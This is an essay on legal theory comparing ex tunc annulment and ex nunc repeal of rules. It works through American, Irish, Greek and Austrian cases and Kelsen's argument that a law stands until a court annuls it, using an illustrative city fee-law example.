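# Ex tunc annulment and ex nunc repeal: removing a rule from the start or only from now on

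## What it means to end a rule now or to undo it from the start

Legal systems remove rules in two basic ways. Removal *ex nunc* (Latin for "from now") takes effect when the competent body pronounces it and leaves the past as it was. Removal *ex tunc* ("from then") takes effect from when the rule was made, so courts and officials afterwards treat the rule as though it had never governed anyone. A rule can also be removed *pro futuro*, from a later date that the body sets when it pronounces the removal. *The Effects of Judicial Decisions in Time* (Popelier, Verstraelen and colleagues, 2014) uses these terms to compare constitutional courts, and *The Legitimation of a Re-enactment of Former Law and Temporal Effects* (Drinóczi and Schneider, 2016) adopts the same classification.

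A rule here is a general norm laid down by someone with authority, such as a statute or a club's bylaw. *Repeal* is removal by the rule-maker. It normally works ex nunc, and logicians often call it abrogation. *Annulment* is removal because the rule was defective, for example because the legislature had no power to pass it. It often works ex tunc, but not always.

### Belonging to the law and binding a court

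Saying a rule has "ended" can mean that it no longer belongs to the legal system or that courts no longer have to apply it. Legal philosophers distinguish a rule's *validity*, its membership in a legal system at a given time, from its *applicability*, a court's duty to apply it to given facts.

*Validity versus Applicability* (Carpentier 2018) gives examples of rules that are valid but not applicable, and the reverse. The French Parliament passed a new Penal Code in 1992, but the code became applicable only on 1 March 1994. In between, it was part of French law and Parliament could have repealed it, but no judge could convict anyone under it. Conversely, a French judge sometimes has to apply a foreign rule that never belonged to French law. "Grandfather clauses" similarly keep a repealed rule applicable to some cases long after it has left the system. Which rules a court must apply therefore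 depends on further rules about application, such as the section of a statute that sets the statute's starting date.

Defining validity as membership is workable but contested. *Juristic Concept of the Validity of Statutory Law* concludes that no single concept, including membership and applicability, captures what lawyers mean by "validity."

### Five dates

Arguments about removed rules go wrong most easily over dates. Five of them matter:

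1. the date on which the legislature made the rule;
2. the date of the facts, such as a sale or an offence;
3. the date on which a legislature or court pronounced the removal;
4. the date on which the removal takes effect;
5. the date on which a court judges the facts.

In *Bradley v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether a repealed sentencing rule still applied to an offence committed before the repeal took effect. A federal statute had set a mandatory five-year minimum sentence for certain narcotics offences and ruled out probation. Congress repealed those provisions in 1970, effective 1 May 1971. The defendants conspired to sell cocaine in March 1971 and were convicted on 6 May, after the repeal date. If the date of judgment had governed, the trial judge could have considered probation. The Court held that the date of the offence governed, because Congress had provided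 in the repealing act that the change did not affect prosecutions for earlier violations.

A rule can be made in stages over several dates, as the French Penal Code was. In *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, a paper on legal search with AI, de Martim (2026) separates three questions that a legal database should be able to answer about any past date: what the text was, whether it was in force, and whether it applied to events on that date. Someone who asks only for the text can get the authentic wording and still be wrong about whether it was in force or applied.

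### A fee law and four traders

Suppose a city's fee law takes effect on 1 January of year 1 and charges 500 for opening a market stall. That spring, a baker opens a stall and pays the 500. A florist also opens one but does not pay, and still owes 500. A fishmonger, whose small stall is exempt from the fee, fails to register it. The city fines the fishmonger 200 under the same law, the fishmonger pays, and the deadline to appeal passes.

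On 1 July of year 2, the competent body decides to remove the law. In the pro futuro version, it sets the removal to take effect on 1 January of year 3. This delay matters to a cheesemonger who opens a stall in September of year 2, because the law is still in force then.

| | Ex nunc | Ex tunc | Pro futuro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker's payment of 500 | City keeps it | City returns it | City keeps it |
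| Florist's debt of 500 | Due or uncollectable, depending on what "ex nunc" means | Never due | Due; the ex nunc doubt arises from 1 January of year 3 |
| Fishmonger's fine of 200 | Stands | Loses its legal basis; city returns it | Stands |
| Cheesemonger's new stall | No fee | No fee | Owes 500 |
| City's total | 1,200 or 700 | 0 | 1,700 if all pay before year 3 |

The ex tunc column shows annulment with full retroactive effect, which real systems tend to limit. German law treats an unconstitutional statute as null from the start, but Drinóczi and Schneider note that legally binding decisions are not reopened except in criminal matters. Under that rule, the fishmonger's refund of 200 could depend on whether the fine counts as criminal.

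Whether a rule ends now or is undone from the start also affects which rule applies in its place. Suppose the fee law had replaced an older fee of 300. In the United Kingdom, under section 16 of the *Interpretation Act 1978*, a repeal does not revive anything no longer in force when the repeal took effect, unless the repealing act shows a contrary intention. New traders would therefore pay nothing. On the German understanding of nullity, the defective law could not displace the older one, which stayed in force all along. The baker would then get back 200 instead of 500, and the florist would owe 300.

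### What "from now" leaves open

The florist's debt fell due in year 1, while the law was in force. The city sues in October of year 2, when the law is no longer in force. Does the florist have to pay?

One answer is that removal ex nunc only stops the rule from applying to new facts. The court still applies it to old facts, so the florist pays 500. This may be called the *saving reading*, after the "saving clauses" legislatures use to preserve old liabilities. The other answer, the *cut-off reading*, is that from 1 July no court may apply the law, even to old facts, so the florist keeps the money. Both readings count as ex nunc because neither undoes the baker's payment. In Carpentier's terms, the law loses its validity on either reading, but it stays applicable to old facts only on the saving reading.

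Courts and legislatures have adopted both ex tunc and ex nunc removal. The Supreme Court recounted in *Bradley* that, at common law, the repeal of a criminal statute ended every prosecution that had not reached its final disposition in the highest court with power to review it. This applied even when the legislature had only replaced the old penalty with a lower one.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied the cut-off reading in *United States v. Chambers* (1934), one of the last cases of American Prohibition. Prosecutors had indicted Claude Chambers and Byrum Gibson in June 1933 for possessing and transporting liquor, and Chambers had pleaded guilty. The Twenty-first Amendment repealed Prohibition on 5 December, and when the case came up for trial the next day, the district judge dismissed it. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal. Chief Justice Hughes reasoned that a prosecution is an application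 of the law, and that "if the prosecution continues, the law must continue to vivify it". The Court expressly left open what would happen to someone whose judgment had become final before the repeal.

Legislatures have mostly chosen the opposite rule. Under the United States Code's *Repeal of statutes as affecting existing liabilities* (2023), a repeal does not extinguish any penalty or liability that someone has already incurred, and courts treat the old statute as still in force when enforcing that penalty or liability. A predecessor with the same terms existed in 1933, but it did not help the prosecutors in *Chambers* because it governed repeals by Congress, and the people had repealed Prohibition by a constitutional amendment without a saving clause. Under the British act of 1978, proceedings over old liabilities may likewise go ahead "as if the repealing Act had not been passed".

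For a debt, the saving reading seems the better default. Under the cut-off reading, the florist, who withheld payment, ends up 500 better off than the baker, who paid on time, and the outcome depends on how quickly the city gets to court. The default is harder to choose for punishment, because a legislature that no longer regards something as a crime may well not want anyone else convicted of it. American courts used to infer this from a bare repeal. Both saving statutes apply unless the repealing act provides otherwise. Choosing between the two readings therefore means presuming what the rule-maker intended, since the phrase "ex nunc" is compatible with both.

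### Why a rule goes and how far back

Removal ex nunc suits a change of mind. A council that now prefers to fund its markets from general taxation has no particular reason to regret last year's fees. If the rule was defective, the defect was there on the first day, which is a reason to remove the rule ex tunc. But the reason for a removal doesn't determine its reach in time. A rule can also be removed ex tunc after a change of mind, or ex nunc because of a defect.

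Austria is the standard example of annulment ex nunc. Drinóczi and Schneider explain that when its Constitutional Court annuls a statute as unconstitutional, the annulment takes effect on the day of publication, or up to 18 months later if the Court sets a deadline. The old statute generally still applies to earlier facts, except in the case that prompted the review. The justification is that citizens should be able to rely on even a faulty rule until the Court officially removes it. Popelier and colleagues place Hungary, France and Italy in the ex nunc group with Austria, and Germany and Belgium in the ex tunc group.

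A repeal can apply retroactively. The American saving provision expressly allows Congress to release old liabilities when it repeals a statute. If the law allows it, the city council could likewise cancel the florist's debt and refund the baker simply because it now considers the fee unwise, without anyone finding the fee law invalid.

A retroactive repeal can also remove only some of a rule's past effects. Governatori and Rotolo (2008), in *Changing Legal Systems*, imagine a 2006 rule that classes anyone with an income below 5,000 euros as needy, and another that gives needy people free council housing. In 2007 the legislature retroactively repeals the income rule, lowers the threshold to 3,000 euros and makes needy people eligible for medical aid. Lawyers might well say that someone with an income of 4,000 euros keeps the right to the house, but that the old classification as needy does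 not carry over into 2007, so the person cannot claim medical aid.

These terms are not always used the same way. Governatori and Rotolo report a view among jurists that abrogation can block some of a rule's past effects but never all of them, because a removal that blocked them all would be an annulment. If annulment is defined this way, by how many past effects it blocks, the Austrian court does not normally annul anything. Defining annulment by the reason for it, a defect in the rule, avoids this awkward result and leaves its effect on the past to be settled separately.

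### What a court does when it finds a defect

In a *declaratory* ruling, a court states a legal position that already existed, while in a *constitutive* ruling it changes that position. Which kind of ruling strikes down a defective law depends on how one views the law's earlier status. If the law was void, meaning it never had effect, the court can only declare this. If it was only voidable, or if, as the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen held, a law stands until a court annuls it, then the ruling brings about the change. Declaratory rulings therefore tend to have ex tunc effect and constitutive rulings ex nunc effect, but there are exceptions. Brewer Carias (2010), in *Constitutional Courts as Positive Legislators in Comparative Law*, covers courts that limit the retroactive effect of declaratory decisions and courts that give constitutive decisions retroactive effect.

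Systems also differ in which courts may act on a defect. Under *centralised review*, only one court can strike down a statute for everyone, as in Austria. Under *diffuse review*, any court may refuse to apply an unconstitutional statute in the case before it, as in the United States.

Carpentier points out that when an American court finds a statute unconstitutional, the statute stays on the books, valid but inapplicable, until the legislature repeals it. Strictly speaking, then, the finding does not remove the statute. According to Carpentier, this matters if the Supreme Court later reverses itself, because the statute then applies again without a new vote, whereas a statute that the French or German constitutional court has struck down would have to go through parliament again.

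## The view that an unconstitutional law was never law

On the traditional American view, an unconstitutional statute was never law, so a court that finds a statute unconstitutional has nothing to remove. Lawyers call this the *void ab initio* ("void from the beginning") doctrine. It is the main argument for treating the removal of a defective law as ex tunc.

### The argument in four steps

The reasoning goes back to *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), in which the U.S. Supreme Court first refused to apply an act of Congress because it conflicted with the Constitution. William Marbury wanted the Court to order the Secretary of State to deliver his commission as a justice of the peace. He relied on a statute that, as Chief Justice John Marshall read it, let him bring the claim directly in the Supreme Court. Marshall concluded that Congress could not give the Court that jurisdiction, and that "an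 act of the Legislature repugnant to the Constitution is void".

The argument has four steps:

1. The constitution is superior law. It creates the legislature and limits what the legislature may do.
2. A legislature that passes an act in conflict with the constitution exceeds its authority.
3. An act that the legislature had no authority to pass is not law.
4. A court that refuses to apply the act therefore finds a nullity that already existed. It does not create one.

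Marshall defended the first step by arguing that, without it, courts would have to apply every statute regardless of the constitution. An act that was void in principle would then be fully binding in practice, and a written constitution would limit nobody.

The second step treats every conflict with the constitution as a lack of power. That fits *Marbury*, where Congress tried to grant jurisdiction that it had no power to grant. It fits less well when a court weighs free speech against privacy and decides that a law burdens either too heavily. It is hard to say that the legislature plainly had or plainly lacked the power to pass such a law on the day of the vote.

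The argument depends mostly on its third step. The first two show only that a court should not apply the act, which is equally compatible with Kelsen's view that the act is law until a court sets it aside. To exclude that view, a defender has to claim that the constitution sets the conditions under which a rule joins the legal system, and that a rule that fails them never joins. This is a claim about validity in the sense of membership, and no precedent can settle it alone.

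*Courts Do Not Nullify Laws*, a chapter in an older American treatise (Chest of Books), contrasts a ruling that a law is unconstitutional with a veto. If the ruling worked like a veto, the law would stop applying only from the date of the decision. Since the ruling declares that the law never had any force, nobody can base a right or a liability on it, even for the period before the decision.

### Bonds from a board that never existed

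The best-known statement of the doctrine comes from *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886). Until 1867, a court of elected justices of the peace governed Shelby County, Tennessee. That year, the state legislature replaced it with a board of commissioners, which bought $300,000 of railroad shares with county bonds. The county took the shares, levied a tax to service the bonds, and paid interest and part of the principal. But Tennessee's highest court held that the legislature had no power to replace the justices.

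A holder of 29 of the bonds, each for $1,000, sued for payment and lost. The bondholder argued that the commissioners were at least officers *de facto*, people who held office in fact, even if unlawfully. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that nobody can hold an office that does not exist, and that the act of 1867 could not have created one. The Court wrote that an unconstitutional act "is not a law; it confers no rights". It added that such an act imposes no duties, affords no protection, creates no office and is "as inoperative as though it had never been passed".

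The county thus kept its shares and escaped the debt. But the same opinion made an exception for people wrongly appointed to a lawful office, approving earlier decisions that upheld their acts. In South Carolina, for example, a governor had appointed a temporary judge under a law that a court later found unconstitutional, and the judge's acts stood. The Court explained that the public has to be able to rely on whoever appears to hold an office, and that "endless confusion" would follow if litigants could question every official's title.

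So even in *Norton* the maxim was too broad. People who appeared before the South Carolina judge were protected, although the judge was appointed under an unconstitutional law. A defender of the maxim can answer that the common-law rule about de facto officers protected them, not the void law. The strength of this defense depends largely on how many other cases that answer can explain.

### Crimes that were not crimes

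The doctrine is most convincing in criminal law. In *Ex parte Siebold* (1880), the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that an offence created by an unconstitutional law is not a crime, so a conviction for it "is not merely erroneous, but is illegal and void". A prisoner convicted under such a law has done nothing that the state had power to punish. If the law had been valid until a court struck it down, the prisoner would have committed a real crime, and release would require some further reason, such as mercy or a special retroactive rule.

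The Court still reasons along these lines. In *Montgomery v. Louisiana* (2016), it required state courts to apply its ban on mandatory life sentences without parole for juveniles even to prisoners whose convictions were already final. The ban was a substantive rule, which puts certain punishments beyond the state's power.

The doctrine also explains the position of someone who disobeys a law that a court later finds unconstitutional. If the city never had power to charge the stall fee, the florist who refused to pay it in year 1 broke no duty, and the court is not being lenient when it dismisses the city's claim.

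Kelsen (1942), in *Judicial Review of Legislation*, recounts that many of the companies subject to the American Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 likewise ignored it from the first day, expecting the courts to strike it down with retroactive effect. The Securities and Exchange Commission let companies register while reserving their constitutional objections, and the Attorney General told federal prosecutors not to enforce the criminal provisions until the act's constitutionality was settled. Kelsen thought the companies' attitude legally "more than questionable", because anyone who disobeys a statute runs the risk that the competent court will uphold it.

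That risk is real, but a defender of the doctrine can accept it. The companies bet on what the law already was, and people can lose such bets. But the episode is weaker evidence for the doctrine than it may look, because the companies would also have escaped liability if the court had retroactively annulled a valid act. Only the doctrine supplies the explanation that they had owed nothing all along.

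### A cancelled debt in Arkansas

This view is hard to apply when people have already obeyed the void law and relied on it. In *Chicot County Drainage District v. Baxter State Bank* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a debt settlement was still binding after the statute that authorized it had been held unconstitutional.

The district, which ran drainage works in Arkansas, had issued bonds in 1924 and had been in default since 1932. A federal act of 1934 let local bodies reduce their debts through a court. Holders of more than two-thirds of the district's debt accepted a plan under which a federal lender bought about $705,000 of the old bonds and the district issued $193,500 of new ones. In March 1936, a federal court approved the plan and cancelled the remaining old bonds, giving their holders a year to claim a share of the money set aside for them. Then the Supreme Court,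 in a case from Texas, held the 1934 act unconstitutional. The owners of fourteen old bonds, who had not taken part in the exchange, sued for payment as though the settlement had never happened.

Two lower courts agreed with them, reasoning from *Norton* that a void act could not support a valid decree. The Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that broad statements like the one in *Norton* need qualification, because a statute's existence before a court strikes it down is "an operative fact and may have consequences which cannot justly be ignored".

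The decision rested on a narrower ground than that sentence. The bondholders had received notice of the 1936 proceedings and could have challenged the act there, but did not. A federal court may decide whether it has jurisdiction, and once its decision is final, the parties cannot reopen it in a new lawsuit. This is the rule of *res judicata* ("a matter already judged"). It would have bound the bondholders whether or not the act of 1934 had ever been law, so the holding is consistent with the doctrine that an unconstitutional law was never law. Hughes's remarks about operative facts are harder to reconcile with that doctrine, because he applied them to vested rights, personal status and public policy as well as final judgments.

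In 1973, four justices of the U.S. Supreme Court went further still. Pennsylvania had promised to reimburse schools for certain services, but the Court had struck down the scheme because it entangled church and state. The justices allowed payment for services already provided, reasoning that an unconstitutional statute is "not absolutely void" but a practical reality on which people rely. On this reasoning, a statute held unconstitutional can help justify a new payment as well as the preservation of an old judgment.

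Hughes cited *The Effect of an Unconstitutional Statute* (1935), a study by the American scholar Oliver Field of how courts handled such cases. Field called the void ab initio rule the traditional doctrine of American courts, but found that they also used others. Under one, a statute is valid until a court declares it invalid. Under another, it is neither wholly valid nor wholly invalid, and its effects depend on the circumstances of each case. "All courts have applied them all at various times and in differing situations", Field wrote. The case-by-case approach is flexible, but Field thought it made outcomes almost impossible to predict. Field criticized the traditional doctrine more harshly, blaming most of the bad decisions in the area on judges who accepted its premise and then could not avoid the conclusions that followed from it.

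Field's survey is good evidence that American law does not follow *Norton* consistently. It is weaker evidence against the doctrine as a theory, since courts may apply a correct theory inconsistently. American practice has also continued to change. After a period of forward-only rulings, *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993) requires full retroactive effect in every case still open on direct review.

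### Who got the tax back in Ireland

Irish courts have held to the doctrine more firmly than American ones. Article 50.1 of the 1937 Constitution kept older laws in force only to the extent that they were consistent with it, so Irish judges treat an inconsistent older law as having lapsed in 1937. They treat an inconsistent later act as void from its enactment.

*Invalidity and Retrospectivity under the Irish and Canadian Constitutions* (O'Neill, 2006) describes how early Irish judges saw the problems this view could cause. In 1972, the Irish Supreme Court struck down the law on ballot papers, which had governed elections since 1923, and a dissenting judge asked whether every election since then was now unconstitutional. Nobody brought a case to find out. In 1976, the Court struck down rules that kept most women and people without enough property off juries. A man convicted by such a jury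 sought release, but he had raised the point only after losing an ordinary appeal, and the Court held that he had acquiesced in the trial.

In *Murphy v Attorney General*, reported in 1982, a married couple challenged provisions of the Income Tax Act 1967 that added spouses' earnings together for tax purposes. The Supreme Court found the provisions unconstitutional on 25 January 1980. According to the Irish parliamentary answer *Supreme Court Decision* (Oireachtas, 1980), the Attorney General's counsel went back to the Court six days later to ask from what date the decision applied.

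According to a summary of *Murphy v Attorney General*, a majority held that the provisions had been void since their enactment and refused to limit the invalidity in time. But it limited the refunds: the Murphys could recover tax only from 1978–79, when they had first effectively challenged the provisions, as *McDonnell v Ireland*, a later Irish case, recounts. Other taxpayers, none of whom had brought a claim by then, could recover nothing. Justice Henchy accepted that people should generally be able to undo what the state had done under an invalid law, but held that "transcendent considerations" can make this undesirable, impractical or impossible. The minority would have dropped the doctrine and made the ruling prospective.

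Most Irish couples had already paid the tax, like the baker who had paid the stall fee, but they did not get their money back. For couples who, like the florist, had not yet paid, the government proposed to charge whatever they would have owed under the old rules for 1979–80 and earlier years. In the Oireachtas debate of 4 June 1980, a minister defended this as equal treatment with those who had paid. The Supreme Court struck down the resulting provision, section 21 of the Finance Act 1980, in *Muckley* in November 1985. *Income Tax Overpayments* (Oireachtas, 1986) shows that members of parliament were soon asking about refunds of tax paid under that section too.

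Together, the two rulings let the State keep most of what it had collected under the void provisions but barred it from collecting the rest, even with a new statute. The nullity therefore mainly protected people who had not yet paid.

### A prisoner under a void law

*A v Governor of Arbour Hill Prison* (2006), decided by the Supreme Court of Ireland, seems to be the kind of case that suits the doctrine best. A man known as A. pleaded guilty in 2004 to unlawful sex with a girl under fifteen, an offence under an act of 1935, and was sentenced to three years in prison. On 23 May 2006, in another defendant's case, the court declared the offence unconstitutional because it allowed no defence of honest and reasonable mistake about the girl's age.

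A.'s lawyers made the four-step argument almost word for word. They argued that the section had not been law since 1937, so it was not law in 2004, which meant that the conviction was a nullity and nothing justified the detention. On 30 May, the High Court agreed and freed A., who had served about half the sentence. On 2 June, the Supreme Court reversed that decision and ordered A.'s arrest, and it gave its reasons in July.

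Chief Justice Murray distinguished between declaring a law unconstitutional and applying that declaration to cases already finally decided. A summary of *A v The Governor of Arbour Hill Prison* quotes Murray as saying that "no legal system comprehends such an absolute or complete retroactive effect". A conviction would remain lawful if the state had relied in good faith on a law then in force and the accused had not challenged it before the case ended. Murray allowed for "wholly exceptional" cases of fundamental unfairness, according to *The Irish Times*' report *'Absolute retroactivity' would deny justice to victims of crime*. In *Murphy v Governor of Mountjoy (The Training Unit)*, an Irish court later held that it was bound by the ruling and refused to release three more prisoners who had pleaded guilty.

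Murray's remark about other legal systems is true of a rule that would reopen everything, but it is less persuasive for criminal convictions, the only matter before the court. German law generally leaves binding decisions alone but makes an exception for criminal convictions, and *Siebold* treats a conviction under a void law as void. One can still distinguish A.'s case because the Irish legislature had power to punish sex with children; the defect was a missing defence, and A. had not claimed at trial to have been mistaken. This suggests that the defect did not affect A., but it does not explain how someone can serve a sentence for an offence that had lapsed 67 years before the conviction.

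O'Neill also objects that A.'s case differed from the tax case. The tax claimants wanted the State to pay for the past, and a court can sensibly limit such payments. A. claimed no damages for the months he had already served. Irish law requires the State to justify a prisoner's *continuing* detention, and the question was whether it could do so from 26 May 2006, when A. applied for release. On this view, the Court did not need to decide anything about retroactivity, and it gave the right to liberty strikingly little weight. The objection is a good one, but the State can answer that the court's sentence justifies each day of detention, and that a sentence normally stands until another court overturns it.

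### When the older law comes back

Greek courts took the doctrine more literally. In 2012, during the debt crisis, parliament cut the pay of groups such as army personnel and university professors as part of its agreement with the country's creditors. In 2014, the Council of State, the supreme administrative court, found the cuts unconstitutional. The older, higher pay scales had therefore stayed in force all along, as under the German understanding of nullity, and the state owed the difference.

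Parliament responded with a retroactive law that reversed only half of the pay cuts. The Council of State treated this as an evasion of its judgment. Parliament had now voted twice against the old pay levels, but neither vote counted. The Council later gave parliament more freedom to change the revived rules.

Here the doctrine removed a burden and also determined which law applied instead, so a nearly bankrupt state was committed to a level of spending that parliament had rejected. A constitutional law scholar who examined the Greek rulings in 2023 argued that this takes the doctrine outside its proper field. When someone faces a penalty, the court can declare the law void and acquit without any action by the legislature. But a pension or salary exists only because a law fixes its amount, and the constitution can forbid a particular cut without requiring the previous amount. Replacing a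 pay scale also involves two decisions, ending the old scale and introducing the new one, and a defect in the second does not necessarily invalidate the first.

The point about the two decisions is sound, but applied alone it would leave the professors with no pay scale until parliament acted, which is worse for them than the cut. A court that follows it also needs a way to avoid that gap, such as giving parliament time to legislate, as the French Constitutional Council did with a pensions law. The Irish cases only partly support the wider claim. The couples who had not paid relied on the nullity as a defence and won, while those seeking refunds were claiming public money and mostly lost. But A., a prisoner facing a penalty, also lost. The distinction between liberties and entitlements is better as advice to courts than as a description of what they do.

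### Does the nullity survive the hard cases?

Defenders of the doctrine answer most of these cases by saying that the courts limited only the remedy, and that the laws were still void from the start. In the Irish tax case, Justice Griffin said that when a statute is void from the start, it does not necessarily follow that everything done under it is void too.

The distinction is defensible, and lawyers use it elsewhere. Suppose a tenant accidentally pays a month's rent twice and sues for the money after the legal deadline has passed. The tenant loses even though the second payment was never owed. In the same way, a tax can be void for everyone even if only a few people can recover what they paid.

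How well the reply works depends on where the limit comes from. It works for the Arkansas bondholders because the rule on final judgments protects all judgments, including mistaken ones, and does not depend on the void act. It also works for the judge in South Carolina.

This works only in part for the Irish tax. The Court created a new limit rather than applying an existing deadline for such claims, because undoing years of tax collection was impractical. The tax had been collected only because everyone had treated the provisions as law, so the void statute's past operation was part of the reason for the limit. This is close to what Hughes meant by an operative fact.

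It works least well for A. Justice McGuinness held that the case "was decided in accordance with the law applicable at the time", according to *The Irish Times*' *Judgments of Supreme Court judges*. If the section lapsed in 1937, there was no such law in 2004. The statement can make sense if validity is separate from applicability, so that the section no longer belonged to Irish law but the trial court still had to apply it. That position is coherent but very different from *Norton*, under which an unconstitutional act imposes no duties on anyone, including judges.

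The reply therefore saves the claim that the legislature lacked authority, but not the claim that the law was "as inoperative as though it had never been passed", because courts take the law's past operation into account when they decide which payments and convictions will stand.

The surviving part of the doctrine still matters in practice. It kept the Irish State from collecting the unpaid tax and brought back the Greek pay scales. But a court could reach both results by annulling a valid law retroactively, so they do not show that the law was already void. The two views differ on the law's status before any ruling. A defender of the doctrine has to say that the section was not law when the Dublin court convicted A. in June 2004, although no court had yet said so and the officials involved all acted on it.

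## Kelsen: a law stands until a court annuls it

For Kelsen, the Irish offence would have been law when the Dublin court convicted A., because no court had yet annulled it. He thought that people who call a statute void from the beginning are really describing a valid statute that a court has annulled retroactively. He also knew the question from practice. He helped to draft the Austrian Constitution of 1920 and, according to *The role of the judiciary* (Techet, 2024), sat on the country's Constitutional Court from 1919 to 1930.

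### One court that annuls for everyone

Before 1920, Austrian courts could check whether the authorities had properly published a statute, but not whether its content was constitutional. Kelsen gives two reasons why the reformers did not give every court that power, as the United States does. Rulings of Austria's highest ordinary court did not bind lower courts, or even the same court in later cases. Administrative authorities would also have had to keep enforcing a statute after a court refused to apply it.

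The Constitution of 1920 therefore reserved the review of statutes to a single Constitutional Court. Kelsen describes the system as it stood on 1 January 1930. When the Court found a statute unconstitutional, it annulled it for everyone. If the rest of the statute could stand without the defective provision, the Court annulled only that provision. The annulment worked ex nunc, except in the dispute that had led to the review. The Court could also postpone the annulment by up to a year, to give parliament time to pass a replacement. The 1920 text had allowed only six months.

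Suppose that early in year 2 the city sues the florist for the unpaid 500, the suit leads to a review of the fee law, and the Constitutional Court annuls the law on 1 July. The florist owes nothing. A grocer who also opened a stall in year 1 and never paid still owes 500, and the baker gets no refund. If the Court instead postpones the annulment to 1 January of year 3, and the florist's judge decides the suit in October, the florist has to pay too. Kelsen explains that judges had to apply a law until its annulment took effect, even in the case that triggered the review.

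Governments could ask for a review without any dispute. The federal government could challenge the statutes of the *Länder*, Austria's provinces, and the provincial governments could challenge federal statutes. Hinghofer-Szalkay, in *The Austrian Constitutional Court*, traces this arrangement to a political compromise in which the federal side wanted a right to challenge provincial laws and had to grant the provinces the same right.

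The Constitutional Court could also start a review itself. If it doubted that a statute it had to apply in a case was constitutional, it interrupted the case and examined the statute. From 1929, the Supreme Court and the Administrative Court could refer statutes from their cases to it too. Private parties could suggest a review but had no right to one.

The Constitutional Court first examined a statute on its own initiative in 1922. The case concerned a Viennese ordinance on cleaning fees, but Techet recounts that Kelsen persuaded the other judges to examine the provincial Act on House Caretakers too. The Court struck down both. Friedrich Austerlitz, a Social Democrat on the bench, feared serious social consequences, and Kelsen replied that practical considerations must not keep the Court from examining a statute.

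### Annulment as legislation in reverse

Kelsen calls annulment a "negative act of legislation" because it has the same character as a statute that repeals another statute. He explains this more fully in *Kelsen on the nature and development of constitutional adjudication*, a translation of a 1928 essay. Legislatures typically make general rules, while courts typically decide individual cases. Removing a rule for everyone changes the general rules as much as making one does, so a court with that power shares in legislation.

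Kelsen's comparison of a constitutional court with a parliament concerns the effect of the court's ruling. The judges have less freedom than a parliament does. The constitution binds a parliament mainly on procedure and leaves it to choose most of the content of its statutes. A constitutional court may remove a statute only if the statute conflicts with the constitution, so most of its work is applying law, as in any other court.

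Kelsen was less consistent about whether the Court's legislative function should affect how its judges were chosen. In 1928, he denied that this function called for any special method of appointment, and he could not fully recommend simple election by parliament. In 1942, he wrote that the two houses of parliament had originally elected Austria's constitutional judges because the Court had a legislative function. His experience of the 1929 reform may explain the change. The reform gave the government more influence over appointments, Kelsen lost his own seat, and he regarded almost all the new judges as followers of the governing side.

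If annulment works like a repeal, an older law does not automatically come back into force. Kelsen imagines a statute that bans certain radio sets and replaces an earlier ban with milder penalties. When a court annuls the new statute, the earlier ban stays repealed, and anyone may make and sell the sets. Kelsen thought this could do more harm than the defect in the statute. By 1930, a clause in the Austrian Constitution brought the older rules back into force together with the annulment, unless the Court decided otherwise. In his 1928 essay, Kelsen had preferred to let the Court choose in each case, because a general rule might revive long-obsolete laws.

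On this theory, the older Greek pay scales would have stayed repealed after the Council of State's ruling. Someone with authority would have had to revive them, and under a clause like the Austrian one, the revived scales would have applied only from then on.

### A reward for the court that asks

The facts of the triggering case predate the annulment, so a strict ex nunc rule would have required the judge to apply the annulled statute to them. Kelsen calls the exception for this case "a technical necessity". Since private parties could not compel a review, the system depended on judges who doubted a statute and were willing to interrupt their own proceedings. If such a judge still had to apply the statute, asking the Constitutional Court would delay the case without changing its outcome. In the 1928 essay, Kelsen describes the limited retroactivity as a reward.

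"Necessity" may be too strong a word for this incentive, because Kelsen himself proposed in 1928 that judges should have a duty as well as a right to refer a doubtful statute, and a judge who takes that duty seriously does not need a reward. The reward also goes mostly to the florist rather than the judge. The florist saves 500 and the grocer does not, although both opened stalls under the same law and neither paid. The only difference is that the florist's case was the first to reach a judge who doubted the law. The incentive can justify this inequality if there would otherwise be too few reviews, but that is a factual question whose answer may vary between judiciaries.

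Kelsen recognized in 1928 that delaying an annulment weakens the incentive. If a statute remains in force for several more months, one judge can hardly be excused from applying it. He was therefore drawn to having the Court annul the statute immediately and revive the older law. Parliament then has time to write a replacement, and the referring judge can still disregard the annulled statute. In the fee example, newcomers would pay the older fee of 300 from 1 July, and the defective law would not need to stay in force until January.

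### Why other past cases stay as they were

Kelsen gives two reasons for the ex nunc rule, and neither depends on his theory of nullity. The first is legal security, because retroactive rulings upset what people and officials have already done. In 1928, he suggested considering a limit of three to five years after which nobody could challenge a statute. The second reason, which he stresses in 1942, is respect for the legislature. Parliament also has authority to interpret the constitution, subject to the Court's control. When it passes a statute, it expresses the opinion that the statute is constitutional, and Kelsen thought others had to respect that opinion until the Court rejected it.

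Legal security justifies only part of the Austrian rule. In the 1928 essay, Kelsen says that an annulment should leave past official decisions alone, but he finds no absolute need to apply the annulled law to earlier facts on which no authority has yet ruled. By that standard, the fishmonger's fine stands, but neither the grocer, whose debt is still undecided, nor the florist has to pay. This is the cut-off reading of ex nunc. Austria adopted the saving reading, under which the grocer pays. That needs further justification, such as fairness to the baker, who paid on time.

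Respect for the legislature is a persuasive reason to annul a law only ex nunc when parliament has debated whether the bill is constitutional, and less so when nobody raised the question. It does not apply to ordinances, the general rules that administrative authorities issue, because parliament did not pass them. Yet the Austrian Court also annulled ordinances ex nunc, although Kelsen considered the administration much more likely than parliament to exceed its powers. Legal security therefore has to be the sole justification for annulling ordinances ex nunc.

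### The argument from competence

Kelsen's better-known claim is more ambitious. "Within a system of positive law there is no absolute nullity", he wrote in 1942, where positive law means law that people have laid down. His argument has six steps:

1. To call an act null is to say that it does not legally exist.
2. Anyone who says this has to explain who is competent to establish it.
3. To avoid anarchy, the legal order gives this power to certain bodies, normally courts.
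4. Until such a body rules, the act legally exists. If it did not, the body would have nothing to judge.
5. The ruling therefore changes the legal position. It is constitutive, even if the judges word it as a declaration.
6. A court that declares a statute void from the start is really annulling it retroactively, which is a kind of retroactive lawmaking.

On Kelsen's view, a law can be annulled retroactively if the constitution allows it. He even accepts that a legal order could authorize every individual to annul an act with retroactive force. Such a system would be hard to distinguish in practice from one in which the act is void, so in this extreme case the dispute is largely about words. *A evolução histórica do conceito de nulidade na jurisdição constitucional* (Bonavides, 2007) quotes Kelsen's later formulation in the *Pure Theory of Law* that, within a legal order, nullity is only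 the highest degree of annullability.

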